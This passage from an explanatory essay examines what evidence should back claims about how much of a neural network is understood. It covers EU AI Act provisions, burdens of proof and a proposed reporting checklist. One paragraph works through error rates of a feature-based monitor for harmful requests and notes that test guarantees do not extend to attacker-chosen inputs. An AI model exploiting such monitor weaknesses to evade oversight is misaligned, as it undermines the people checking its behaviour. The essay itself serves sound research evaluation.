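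In the imaginary audit, this invalidates the study's central claim. That may be too harsh, because a component that suppresses "unclear" could matter a lot in a hospital. The two metrics measure different things, so the study should have reported both or justified its choice.

Lan and colleagues have yet to attract users for their platform, but part of the checking can already be done without a platform. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents a system that evaluates interpretability research by running it instead of only reading the write-up. Its developers tried it on 30 research outputs, some by people and some by AI agents.

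### What European law requires

Mahale quotes the EU AI Act from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Under Annex IV, point 2(b), a provider's technical documentation for a high-risk AI system must cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Under point 2(e), it must assess the technical measures people need to interpret the system's outputs. Article 86(1) gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

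None of these passages mentions neurons, circuits or the share of a network that has been explained. Article 13 separately requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, but Lan and colleagues report that guidance on the Act acknowledges that the required level is unclear. There seems to be no official guidance on what interpretability evidence would satisfy Annex IV or Article 86. Mahale's rule about how many analyses must agree is a proposal to fill that gap, not a legal test.

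These provisions also probably don't call for evidence about neurons or circuits. A bank could probably describe the general logic of its credit model without explaining any of its neurons. A rejected applicant wants to know that her short employment history counted against her, not that the decision arose in the early layers.

Mahale allowed for this by testing a separate kind of claim for affected people, about which part of the input mattered. Even in the simplest form of this test, which had only two possible claims, 39.5% of pairs of analyses disagreed. A 2023 circular from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was more specific than the EU provisions. As Lan and colleagues describe it, a lender who refused credit because of someone's spending had to identify which behaviour led to the refusal. An overall percentage can't give the lender the correct reason for an individual refusal.

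### Who has to show what?

The burden of evidence determines who has to produce evidence for a claim, and how much, before others should act on it. That burden depends on how they will use the claim.

Someone offering a research lead has to show only that it is worth testing. If one neuron description in five is right and each takes an hour to check, a colleague will confirm a good one about every five hours, which may be well worth the time. Whoever offers the lead should explain how they found it and what would refute it, so that anyone interested can test it.

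The threshold is different for a monitoring tool, because people will act on its alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor based on one feature catches 90% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It will raise about 1,090 alarms, of which 90 are real. That error rate may be acceptable if staff review each alarm, but not if the service automatically suspends the user. So whoever deploys the monitor has to measure its errors on realistic traffic, but doesn't have to explain the rest of the model or even label the feature correctly.

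A developer who claims that a model is safe because researchers understand its internals has a much heavier burden of proof, since the claim also covers inputs that nobody has tried. The developer has to show that the unexplained part of the model can't cause a failure, and critics shouldn't have to find one first.

Even a perfect test result gives limited assurance. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches between the first block of their model and their explanation on 80,000 test formulas, so they reported an upper limit of 0.0037% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. If a safety test gave the same result, a service with ten million requests a day could have up to 374 failures a day. The limit applies only to inputs like the ones tested, not to inputs that an attacker has chosen.

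### Would strict standards stifle exploration?

Lan and colleagues take seriously the objection that formal standards could discourage creative work, especially in a young field whose methods change quickly. The 2023 descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons would have failed most of the standards above, but they gave other researchers something to test and improve. If OpenAI had waited to publish them until they passed causal tests, the field would probably have learned less.

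They reply that guidelines should be minimal, open to revision and backed by evidence, and that broad methods such as steering and circuit discovery will outlast particular tools. This is sensible, but people will still disagree about which requirements are minimal.

It is better to let researchers publish weak claims, labeled as weak, than to reject them. Mechanistic Validity has a scale for this that runs from "proposed" through "causally suggestive", "mechanistically supported" and "triangulated" to "validated". An exploratory result can start as "proposed". To count as triangulated, a claim needs support from at least two search procedures. In Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, the explanation of modular addition in a small transformer counts as validated within its scope.

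People drop labels when they repeat a claim. Cammarata called his essay a working hypothesis and his audits preliminary, but "90% of neurons" is easy to repeat without either qualification, so the label needs to be in the same sentence as the number.

### A reporting list

The following list is a synthesis of these proposals and of the problems with the figures for neurons, features and circuits. None of the sources proposes it in this form. A claim about how much of a model is explained should report:

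1. How strong the claim is, and what use the researcher has in mind for it.
2. The model, the unit, the total, any weighting, and anything left out of the count.
3. The inputs, and the range of activations examined.
4. What "explained" covers: when a part is active, what effect it has, or how the parts work together.
5. The test and the pass mark, and whether the researcher chose them before seeing the results.
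6. The score for a suitable baseline, such as random directions, an untrained network or mismatched descriptions.
7. The margin of error, and how much the figure changes with another analyst or other reasonable settings.
8. What is known about the parts that failed.
9. The assumptions behind any causal claim, a result that would refute the claim, and the materials for repeating the work.

Applied to "90% of neurons are understood", the list gives something like this, with blanks for what the figure doesn't come with:

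> Nick Cammarata estimates, as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B do one main job, counting all poles equally. About 7% do two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He examined ____ of ____ poles, selected by ____, on text from ____, and considered activations above ____. A pole could pass even if it responded more weakly to related things, where "related" means ____. He chose this rule ____ (before/after) seeing the results. The same procedure passed ____% of random directions. A second judge agreed on ____% of the poles, and the margin of error is ____. ____ would refute the estimate.

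Goodfire's companion paper can't supply these missing details, because it tested a different model and didn't report a share of poles. The most important missing details are the definition of "related" and the score for random directions, which would show whether that definition is too loose.

The word "understood" doesn't appear in the full claim, because Cammarata estimated only how many poles have one main job.
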